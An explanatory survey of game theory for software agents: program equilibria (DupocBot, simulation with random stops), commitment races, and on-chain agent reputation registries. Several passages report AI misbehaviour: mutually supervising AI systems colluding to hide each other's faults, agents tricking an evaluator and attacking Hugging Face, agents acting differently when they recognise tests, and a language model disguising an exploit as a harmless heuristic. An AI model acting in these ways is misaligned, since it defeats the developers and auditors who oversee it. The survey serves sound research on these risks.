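Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), two copies get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who switches to defection gets 5 because the other still cooperates. Here the switch changes the program's text, so the other program defects too.

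The idea works in other games too. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that Tennenholtz proved programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it to. Mutual defection is one of these outcomes, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

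However, the exact-copy program is brittle. If two companies each write one and the two versions differ only in a comment or a variable name, both programs defect even though they follow the same rule. To cooperate, the companies would have to agree on every character beforehand.

### Looking for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every possible text of up to *k* characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

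No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system is sound, which means that everything the system proves is true. DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, so it never cooperates with a program that defects. It therefore always gets at least its security level of 1. This holds for every value of *k*, even if the opponent's designer has searched DupocBot's code for weaknesses.

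Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, though this is less obvious. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what the two copies would do, about 95% predicted that both would defect. They usually reasoned that the first copy would have to prove that the second proves that the first proves, and so on, which no finite proof could contain.

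The proof avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. DupocBot's code establishes one fact at the outset: if there is a proof of at most *k* characters that both copies cooperate, they will find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, shows how to get from a fact of this kind to an actual proof of cooperation. The version with a length limit works roughly like this:

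1. Construct a sentence Ψ with the content "if Ψ has a short proof, then both copies cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.
2. Suppose Ψ has a short proof. The formal system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both copies cooperate. It is longer than the proof of Ψ, but still fits within *k* characters if *k* is large.
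3. Both copies would find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ has a short proof, both copies cooperate. That is the content of Ψ, so Ψ is now proved.
4. This proof of Ψ is itself short. Ψ therefore has a short proof, and it follows from Ψ that both copies cooperate.

Written out in full, the argument is a proof of cooperation that each copy can find. The proof fits within the search limit *k* because its length grows much more slowly than *k*. It has to include the number *k*, which takes only 13 digits to write when *k* is a trillion, but it doesn't have to repeat the search.

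The same logic can produce defection. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when *k* is large, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the argument above gives a proof of defection. This happens even though CupodBot looks friendlier than DupocBot and never takes advantage of a cooperator. Critch and colleagues suggest that organisations about to open their procedures to each other should first adopt DupocBot's rule of cooperating once they know the other side will cooperate.

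Programs can also cooperate when their choices are partly random. Critch and colleagues describe a version that searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.95, two copies both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

A larger *k* makes the search much slower, because the time needed to try every text grows exponentially with its length. If the designers had the programs check the proof of mutual cooperation first, two copies would finish in a fraction of a second, but a partner with different code might need a different proof. DupocBot also defects against a program whose code is too complicated to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated.

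### Simulating with a random stop

A program can also learn what another program will do by running it. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that breaks this chain by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that action.

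Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 0.05. The first program usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, until one of the simulated copies cooperates without starting another simulation. The copy that was running it then cooperates too, and so does every copy back up the chain, so both players always cooperate and get 3. Each copy starts another simulation with probability 0.95, so the chain averages 0.95/0.05 = 19 nested simulations and reaches 100 in about 0.6% of games.

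A player whose program always defects gets 5 if the other program stops immediately and 1 if it doesn't. The average is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, far less than 3. A program that defects at random 10% of the time also averages less than 3, about 2.91, because the other program copies the defections that occur in its simulations.

Unlike DupocBot, this program can lose slightly to a defector. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer:

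| ε | Average number of nested simulations | Average for a defector | Average for the program facing the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, except that it responds to a simulation of the other program instead of to the previous round. It works without analyzing the other program's code, so it could in principle play against a large neural network. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it also forms a cooperative equilibrium with a proof-based program like DupocBot, so two designers don't have to agree on how their programs will check each other.

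Both methods assume that checking doesn't reduce a player's payoff. If it does, a player facing one of these programs would do better to submit a program that always cooperates, which gets the same 3 with nothing deducted for checking. But the other player could then defect safely. Alice had the same problem when she had to pay to simulate Bobble's AI.

With three players, the chain of simulations can branch forever. A program that simulates each of the other two with probability 0.95 starts 1.9 new simulations on average, and each of those starts 1.9 more. Simulating only one of the others, chosen at random, would stop the branching, but the program might then punish the wrong player. If it sees the second player defect, it can't tell whether that player defected unprovoked or was punishing the third.

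Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game each program simulates before it acts. The simulated programs receive the sequence with its beginning removed, so they have fewer rounds left to simulate and the process has to end. Programs that simulate each other this way can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation without shared random numbers can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's exact-copy method can.

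### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs for such games. They first showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6% correct, though that is far from the certainty of a proof. It still got 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless ones, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies.

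They then had instances of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each pair of instances wrote new programs ten times, and each time the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The programs could read each other's current code during play, and before writing a new program, each instance could study its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some instances only to maximise their scores, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponents when it helped.

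All three types of model scored best against the cooperative models, which lost some points to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call this exploitation moderate. They report average scores but not how often one program exploited another. The models allowed to deceive did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs read each other's code most in the first round of writing, and much less after that. The models themselves still responded to what their opponents had written. Another language model judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous code. The programs also became simpler, as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat that respond to the history of play. The programs may therefore have cooperated mainly because they met repeatedly, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models could write programs that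 cooperate in a single round.

One of the deceptive models exploited its opponent in a second game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. It noticed that its opponent's program always followed the same simple rule, and wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next step and chose the best reply. It planned to disguise this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The final program used harmless-looking names, but a careful reader could still have found the prediction step.

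In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just exact copies. In each of ten matches, two instances wrote their programs independently, and the programs played 20 rounds. They cooperated in 85.5% of moves overall. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These programs look much less brittle than the exact-copy program, but the prompt also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit-for-tat. Programs that did only that could have done as well without reading any code.

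### Eight programs checked by machine

It is easy to make mistakes when working out by hand what programs like DupocBot will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, therefore rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They worked out how eight programs play against each other when *k* is large. The table shows four of them, with the row program's move first:

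| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, defect | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| **Always defects** | Defect, cooperate | Defect, defect | Defect, defect | Defect, defect |
| **DupocBot** | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, cooperate |
| **CupodBot** | Cooperate, cooperate | Defect, defect | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |

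Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperated, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues' proof uses the symmetry between the two programs. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and in their proof system it also turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot gets 0 because neither program finds the proof it searches for, so each plays its default move.

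Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in one of Critch and colleagues' examples, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. Critch and colleagues thought that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, but for large *k* it defects against everyone. If the program can prove the condition, it defects, and the condition is then true because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program can prove the condition.

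Two of the 36 pairings depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that another program's search fails. Some programs cooperate only after their own search finds nothing. If DupocBot can't prove within *k* characters that such a search fails, it defects against a program that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that DupocBot can't find such a proof, and repeated their analysis with the opposite assumption.

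Duclaux and colleagues then looked for equilibria among the eight programs. Both players always cooperate in some equilibria, always defect in others, and cooperate 61% of the time in one. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot with a probability of at least one in nine. They also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs spread, and every population ended up cooperating fully. Under the opposite assumption about the open question, 95.9% of populations did.

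### Partial knowledge of the other program

Agents often know something about each other without having the full code. They may know which company made the other agent or be able to send it test questions. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a signal, which it uses to assign a probability to each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is above a chosen threshold. Transparency is the share, from 0 to 1, of the uncertainty about the other program that the signal removes.

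More transparency generally led to more cooperation, and the change was abrupt. With the threshold at 80%, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With the threshold at 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough when the signal reflected how the programs behave, and 0.07 when it reflected the structure of their code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Under the opposite assumption about the open question, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single tipping point.

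Programs can also rely on a much simpler signal. Duclaux and colleagues describe games that Oesterheld and others introduced in 2023, in which each program sees only a number that measures how similar the two programs are. A program can cooperate when the number is high enough. This works if a player who switches to a defecting program lowers the number enough to lose the other program's cooperation.

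Signals don't help if players can change their behaviour without changing the signal. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. If others can observe an agent only in tests, and the agent can recognise real use, it can behave differently there without changing the signal.

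The experiment also assumes that everyone picks one of the eight known programs. A real attacker could write a ninth program that resembles DupocBot but defects. The partially informed version of DupocBot could cooperate with it and get nothing, because its proofs cover only the programs it treats as possible opponents. A transparency of 0.48 therefore isn't safe for agents in general.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

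Two agents that cooperate with each other may be colluding against somebody else. For example, if two shops use pricing agents, the agents could cooperate to avoid a price war and keep both shops' prices high, so customers would pay more.

Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned about AI systems that supervise each other. A developer may use one system to check another's work, or have two systems criticise each other's answers. Each system may gain by reporting the other's faults, but both may prefer that neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the developer wants the systems to defect by reporting faults. If they can read each other well enough to cooperate, they stay silent and the supervision fails. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should pay attention to how much such agents can learn about each other.

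They mention the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to trick an evaluator. Some of those agents ended their own runs to get information for others. The incident shows that agents can work together against the people testing them, but it doesn't show that these agents inspected each other's code or weights to do so.

The same transparency can therefore protect agents from each other and harm the people who rely on them. A business may want its purchasing agent and a supplier's agent to read each other, but an auditor would want to prevent a system and its checker from doing so.

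### From short programs to neural networks

DupocBot is a few lines long, but a language model consists of billions of learned numbers. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If DupocBot couldn't prove that the network would cooperate, it would defect, even if the network was going to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues didn't run the proof searches even for their eight programs, because the searches would have taken far too long. Instead, they proved what the searches would find, using about 159,000 lines of Lean code, most of it written by language models.

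Simulation doesn't require proofs, but each side has to give the other a working copy of its agent, and the recipient could also search that copy for weaknesses. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma have nothing to hide, but a seller's agent may know the lowest price its owner would accept, which a buyer could learn from the copy.

A language model could instead write a short program that makes the decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. Other agents could then analyse the program without understanding the model. The experiment didn't test whether code written by language models can pass formal checks of this kind. Agents that can see each other may also still not learn to cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to do so.

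Like Alice's simulation, all of these methods can fail if the other side runs a different program from the one it showed. DupocBot would then find a valid proof about the wrong program, cooperate, and get 0, unless it also had evidence of which program is running (attestation).

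## Commitments, threats and the choice not to look

An agent can safely cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if it reads the counterparty's program before acting. In other games, an agent that reads the other's program first and responds sensibly loses if the counterparty knows it will respond.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The row driver's payoffs come first:

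| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, swerving has an average payoff of −*q* and going straight has an average payoff of (1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 1 − 11*q*, so swerving is better when *q* is above 10%.

Suppose one driver predicts the other and plays her best response. Her opponent knows this, so he throws his steering wheel out of the window where she can see it. She correctly predicts that he will go straight, so she swerves and loses 1, while he gains 1. He has exploited her habit of acting on her predictions. If she had been driving with her eyes shut, and he had known it, throwing away the wheel would have gained him nothing. The free simulation lowered the simulator's payoff from 2 to 1 in the same way.

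A player can gain an advantage in bargaining by making an irreversible commitment. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea to Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that such a commitment can serve as a threat. *Strategic moves and commitment* separates unconditional moves, such as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, from threats and promises, which depend on what the other side does.

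Both drivers can reason this way. Suppose each driver either looks first or commits to going straight without looking, and two drivers who look will both swerve. If the other driver commits with probability *p*, a driver who looks first averages −*p* and one who commits averages 1 − 11*p*. Committing is better if *p* is below 10%. A driver who puts *p* at 5% expects to average 0.45 by committing and −0.05 by looking. If both drivers make that estimate, both commit and both lose 10.

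### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, generalised the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reputation at stake.

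Between two such agents, the one that commits first controls the other. "First" here means before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. For example, a commitment made on Monday has no influence on one made on Friday by an agent that hasn't heard about it.

This means that learning more can hurt an agent. If it spends another hour thinking about its rival, it may realise that the rival has already committed, and then it will give way. So it has a reason to commit while it still knows little about the rival or about what a good commitment would be. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better collectively if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing early.

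Even agents that only want to defend themselves can end up in conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two agents resolve to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which made $70 the fair price for the bicycle. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

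Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and the second has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each 62.5% of its maximum, which is $6.25 for the first and $3.75 for the second. If the first has committed to refusing less than $6.25 and the second to refusing less than $5, they can't make a deal and both get nothing.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem. Costly threats are fairly rare among people, partly because people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. An AI system able to rewrite its own code could make a threat like that and be certain to carry it out. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate how often agents would commit too early.

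### Choosing a policy before learning

An agent could decide in advance how to respond to anything it might learn. Decision theorists call it updateless if it chooses this policy using its original beliefs and keeps to it even when later evidence makes another action look better. The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this approach in a reply to Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He argued that such an agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted. For example, it doesn't have to swerve in a game of chicken just because it sees the other driver throw a steering wheel out of the window.

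The agent still has to choose a policy. Suppose a share *p* of drivers have already committed to going straight, and the rest predict the agent's policy and respond to it. If the agent's policy is to swerve for anyone who goes straight, all the drivers go straight and the agent gets −1 every time. If its policy is always to go straight, it gets −10 against the committed drivers and 1 against the others, for an average of 1 − 11*p*, which is better than −1 when *p* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

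An agent that initially puts *p* at 5% therefore prefers the policy of going straight to the policy of giving way, and one that puts it at 20% prefers the reverse. Two agents that both start at 5% will crash, even though each can see the other coming. Soto objects that the best policy depends on these initial beliefs, and he has seen no convincing argument that different agents will start with compatible ones. Yudkowsky's reply removes the reason to avoid information, but it doesn't prevent the crash.

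### Refusing on principle

An agent could also refuse anything it regards as exploitation, without calculating whether refusing is in its interest. Many people who played against extortionate programs behaved a little like this. Nobody gains by threatening an agent that never gives in, so counterparties that know its rule and care about their own payoffs should leave it alone.

The rule doesn't help against a driver who has already thrown away his wheel, perhaps because he expected everyone to swerve. Refusing to swerve then loses 10, while swerving loses 1. Suppose an agent known to give in would face a committed driver every time, while a refuser would face one only with probability *p* and otherwise get 0. The refuser loses 10*p* on average and the other agent loses 1, so refusing is better if *p* is below 10%.

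The agent must also be able to recognise exploitation. If its definition is too narrow, a counterparty can search for a demand that falls outside it, much as the Go adversary searched for positions that KataGo misjudged. If the definition is too broad, the agent will reject honest offers. The two agents dividing $10 both refused on principle, and neither thought it was bullying the other.

### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

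Yudkowsky has proposed a rule for the ultimatum game in which the receiver accepts unfair offers often enough to save part of the money, but not often enough to make them profitable for the sender.

Suppose the sum is 10 and the receiver considers 5 fair. A sender that offers 3 will keep 7 if the receiver accepts. If the receiver accepts with a probability just under 5/7, the sender expects just under 5, which is slightly less than it would get from a fair offer. The limits for other offers follow in the same way:

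| Offer | Receiver accepts with probability | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5 |
| 4 | Just under 83.3% | 3.3 |
| 3 | Just under 71.4% | 2.1 |
| 2 | Just under 62.5% | 1.2 |
| 1 | Just under 55.6% | 0.6 |

The receiver goes a little further below the limit for worse offers, so that the sender always loses by offering less.

A sender can't gain by committing to an offer of 3, because the receiver responds to the offer and ignores how it came about. If the sender really can't change its offer, the receiver still averages about 2.1, whereas always refusing would leave it with nothing.

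The rule also works in Chicken. If the fair outcome is that both swerve, a driver facing an opponent committed to going straight should swerve with a probability just under 10/11. At 90%, the opponent averages 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, slightly less than the 0 he could have had by swerving. The driver averages −1.9, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but much better than the −10 from never swerving.

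But the rule is a weak deterrent. If the receiver accepts an offer of 3 with probability 70%, the sender averages 4.9 and the receiver 2.1. Compared with a fair split, the sender loses 0.1 and the receiver loses 2.9. A sender that wants to look tough to others might readily accept that loss. The receiver can increase the sender's loss by accepting the offer less often, but this also reduces its own average.

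When the two sides disagree about fairness, they waste money even if both are sincere. In the $10 example, the second agent thinks the first should get $5, so it accepts the demand for $6.25 with a probability just under 5/6.25, or 80%. On average, the first agent gets almost $5 and the second almost $3, so together they lose about $2 instead of the whole $10. However, the first agent would get only slightly more by accepting the other's standard, so it has little reason to reconsider.

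A receiver can also exaggerate what it considers fair. If it insists on 8 out of 10, a sender that looks only at consequences will offer 8. A sender that considers 5 fair can protect itself with the same rule, by offering 8 with a probability just under 5/8 and otherwise making an offer the receiver will reject. Each side also has to know what the other stands to gain. A receiver that thinks the sum is 10 when it is 20 will accept an offer of 5 every time.

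### Could capable agents solve the problem technically?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argues that very capable agents need not hurry to commit. An agent loses its advantage only when it reads the other side's commitment, so it can avoid simulating the other side, think for as long as it likes, commit, and only then look at what the other side has committed to. It would expect the other side to do the same and choose a demand likely to be compatible with the other side's.

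The post proposes penalties that grow with the size of any mismatch. Suppose two agents each demand 51% of a pie and start with half. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Each agent's final share *s* is then 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *s*), which gives *s* = 47. The demands exceed the pie by 2 points, and the penalties destroy 6% of it. If both demand 60%, the same rule leaves each with only 20%, so the agents still need to guess each other's demands fairly accurately.

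Within days, the post's author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent can improve its commitment by adding an exception to give way to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. An updateless driver who could identify such opponents would swerve for them and go straight against the rest, averaging 1 − 2*p* instead of 1 − 11*p*. The exception can't have encouraged those opponents to commit, since they didn't know about it. But if many agents add this exception, committing early and in ignorance becomes advantageous after all, and the race resumes. The author now claims only that the penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

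Soto also doubts that greater intelligence is enough. As a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but no better at beating a copy of itself. Smarter agents will likewise get better at coordinating, but also at getting a little more than their share.

*Boomerang* proposes that agents register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and that each commitment become binding only after a fixed delay. Before the delay ended, the agent would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment. That decision could depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's commitment became binding first.

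Suppose Alice commits to going straight, and Bob, who hasn't heard, does the same a second later. Bob can then submit "withdraw if Alice keeps hers", and they won't crash. Alice still benefits from committing first, so agents still have a reason to rush. The protocol also fails if she can make a binding commitment outside it, which the proposal describes as the hardest part to prevent.

### Sharing a secret only with a committed counterparty

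Agents can also end up in conflict because one of them can't safely prove something it knows. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and Country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. Country 2 then expects to get 60 from a war if its army is strong and 20 if it is weak, and it won't accept less. If Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that the army is strong, it does better to offer 20 and risk a war than to offer 60. Offering 20 gets it 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 on average, while offering 60 leaves it with 40.

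If the army is in fact strong, the two countries fight, and Country 1 expects only 20. A split of 70 for Country 2 and 30 for Country 1 would have left each 10 better off. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. Country 1 knows that the weak point is in one of two places and won't risk attacking the wrong one, but it would attack if it knew which place was right. If Country 2 would lose more than 10 from that attack, it will keep the inspectors out.

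DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Country 2's program reveals the information only if Country 1's program has committed to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, Country 2's program withholds the information and punishes Country 1. They prove that such programs can sustain every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others punish it and withhold their private information.

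They also show how to build these programs by extending Oesterheld's method of simulating with a random stop. An opponent can exploit the programs slightly, gaining at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if the chance of stopping at each step is 1%.

The method works only if nobody can fake evidence about private facts and each side can prove it is running the program it has shown. Sharing a program could reveal the secret, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the agents inspect each other in a secure environment, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything it shouldn't. They wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. The countries would still have to agree on a split, and they could race to commit to different ones.

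### Making conflict less costly

Agents that can't agree on who should win may still agree to make conflict less harmful. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals as a way to deflect threats. An agent with a surrogate goal treats something harmless as if it mattered as much as what its owner cares about.

Suppose a criminal threatens to sink a ship unless the owner's agent pays. If the agent would pay just as readily to save a worthless buoy, the criminal can threaten the buoy instead, and if the agent refuses, the owner loses only the buoy. This works if the criminal believes the agent would pay for the buoy and finds it at least as easy to attack as the ship. The agent must also be no more willing to pay than before, or the owner will lose more money to threats.

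Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement, in 2022. It is an agreement made before a game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would be without it, however they would have played, so the players don't have to agree on who would have won.

Making the worst outcome less bad can leave both players worse off. Suppose the two drivers in Chicken fit airbags, so that a crash gives each of them a payoff of −2 instead of −10. Going straight is now less dangerous, so in the equilibrium where both randomise, each driver does it 50% of the time instead of 10%. Each driver's average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5.

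Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by changing all the payoffs together. They use a version of Chicken with different numbers:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
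| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice or gamble a driver prefers, so the drivers should play the new game the same way as the old one. A driver who was sure of winning by going straight loses nothing by agreeing.

The extra value comes from the second driver's option to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and himself 0. He would never normally choose it, because he always does better by swerving. Under the agreement, each driver writes down "straight" or "swerve", and the two notes determine what they do. If the first writes "straight" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to him, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "straight", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average of −2.

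The drivers can still race to commit to writing "straight", but if both do, they lose 2 instead of 9. The method requires them to bind themselves to the whole agreement, including the payments. They must also expect to play both games the same way, an assumption about their behaviour that the mathematics can't guarantee.

There must also be something to gain in outcomes other than the crash. In the first version of Chicken, the two drivers' payoffs in each of the other three outcomes add up to 0, the highest total available, so improving one of those outcomes for one driver makes it worse for the other. The drivers could only soften the crash, which would encourage both to go straight. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can get around this in almost any game whose total payoff varies if they can find an outsider willing to buy a contract that pays according to what the players write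 down.

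## Records, stakes and checks between agents that are strangers

Most agents that meet online can't read each other's code. A buyer's agent that finds an unknown translation agent in a directory needs other evidence, such as reviews from earlier customers or a deposit that the translator would lose by cheating. In 2025, developers began building shared systems to provide this evidence, and researchers have since measured how well one of them works.

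### A public register of agents

Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different companies find and message each other. Each agent publishes an agent card, a short file that lists its identity, skills and contact details. The agent's owner writes the card, and A2A doesn't check whether it is true. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, point out that this approach suits organisations that already know which agents they are admitting, but gives strangers little basis for trusting each other.

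De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed an addition in *ERC-8004* (2025), a draft standard for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single owner can rewrite it. The system went live there in January 2026, and its design has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a registration file. The file describes the agent, says where to reach it, and can include its A2A card.
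- The reputation registry holds scores from customers. A customer can add tags, such as "uptime", and a link to further details, such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry holds the results of independent checks. For example, a validator might repeat the agent's work, with a deposit at risk if it reports falsely.

Before a deal under Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, an agent would read the other agent's registration file, look up its average score among reviewers the first agent trusts, and check whether anyone has validated its work. The standard says security should be proportional to the value at risk, with ordering a pizza at one extreme and making a medical diagnosis at the other. Customer reviews might be enough for the pizza, but the diagnosis would call for validation. Each agent decides how much evidence it needs.

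### What the registries contained

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
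| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviews from suspicious groups of reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

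Only about 7% of all registered agents had a valid file that listed a service. Most of the rest were placeholders.

The suspicious groups consist of reviewers whose digital wallets received their first money from the same source. This often indicates a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, but it isn't proof, because honest customers could also share a source of funds. Still, many of these reviewers worked through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and tags, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had sent any payment of the type that Xiong and colleagues looked for, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the reviews. The evidence suggests that few of the reviews were genuine, though the exact number is unknown.

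The way the registry averages scores makes manipulation easier. It accepts almost any number, so some reviewers entered an agent's revenue in dollars where others entered a rating out of 5 or 100. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, a single new review can move the average to any target *t* by giving this score:

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to 0. Limiting scores to 0–100 would prevent this, but an agent with four reviews averaging 85 would still need only two perfect reviews to reach 90. Depending on the blockchain, 68% to 88% of agents rated out of 100 needed five or fewer perfect reviews to reach an average of 90. Five reviews on Base cost little more than a cent.

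These scores also protected very little money. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, still 259 times the cost of a review. Xiong and colleagues didn't examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

They recommend replacing the average with the median, which an attacker can control only by writing about half of the reviews. On Base, however, the suspicious groups wrote over 90% of the reviews. Their proposal to tie each review to a payment or a completed task would help more, but a seller could still pay itself through a second wallet. They therefore also suggest limiting the influence of reviewers that share a source of funds.

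One version of the standard required reviewers to have signed permission from the agent they were reviewing, but the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied didn't require this. Such a rule would stop strangers from posting hostile reviews, but an agent could still sign permissions for its own fake customers.

Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the third registry on any of the three blockchains, so nobody had validated anything through it and the checks intended for the riskiest work were missing. Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little activity, according to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026).

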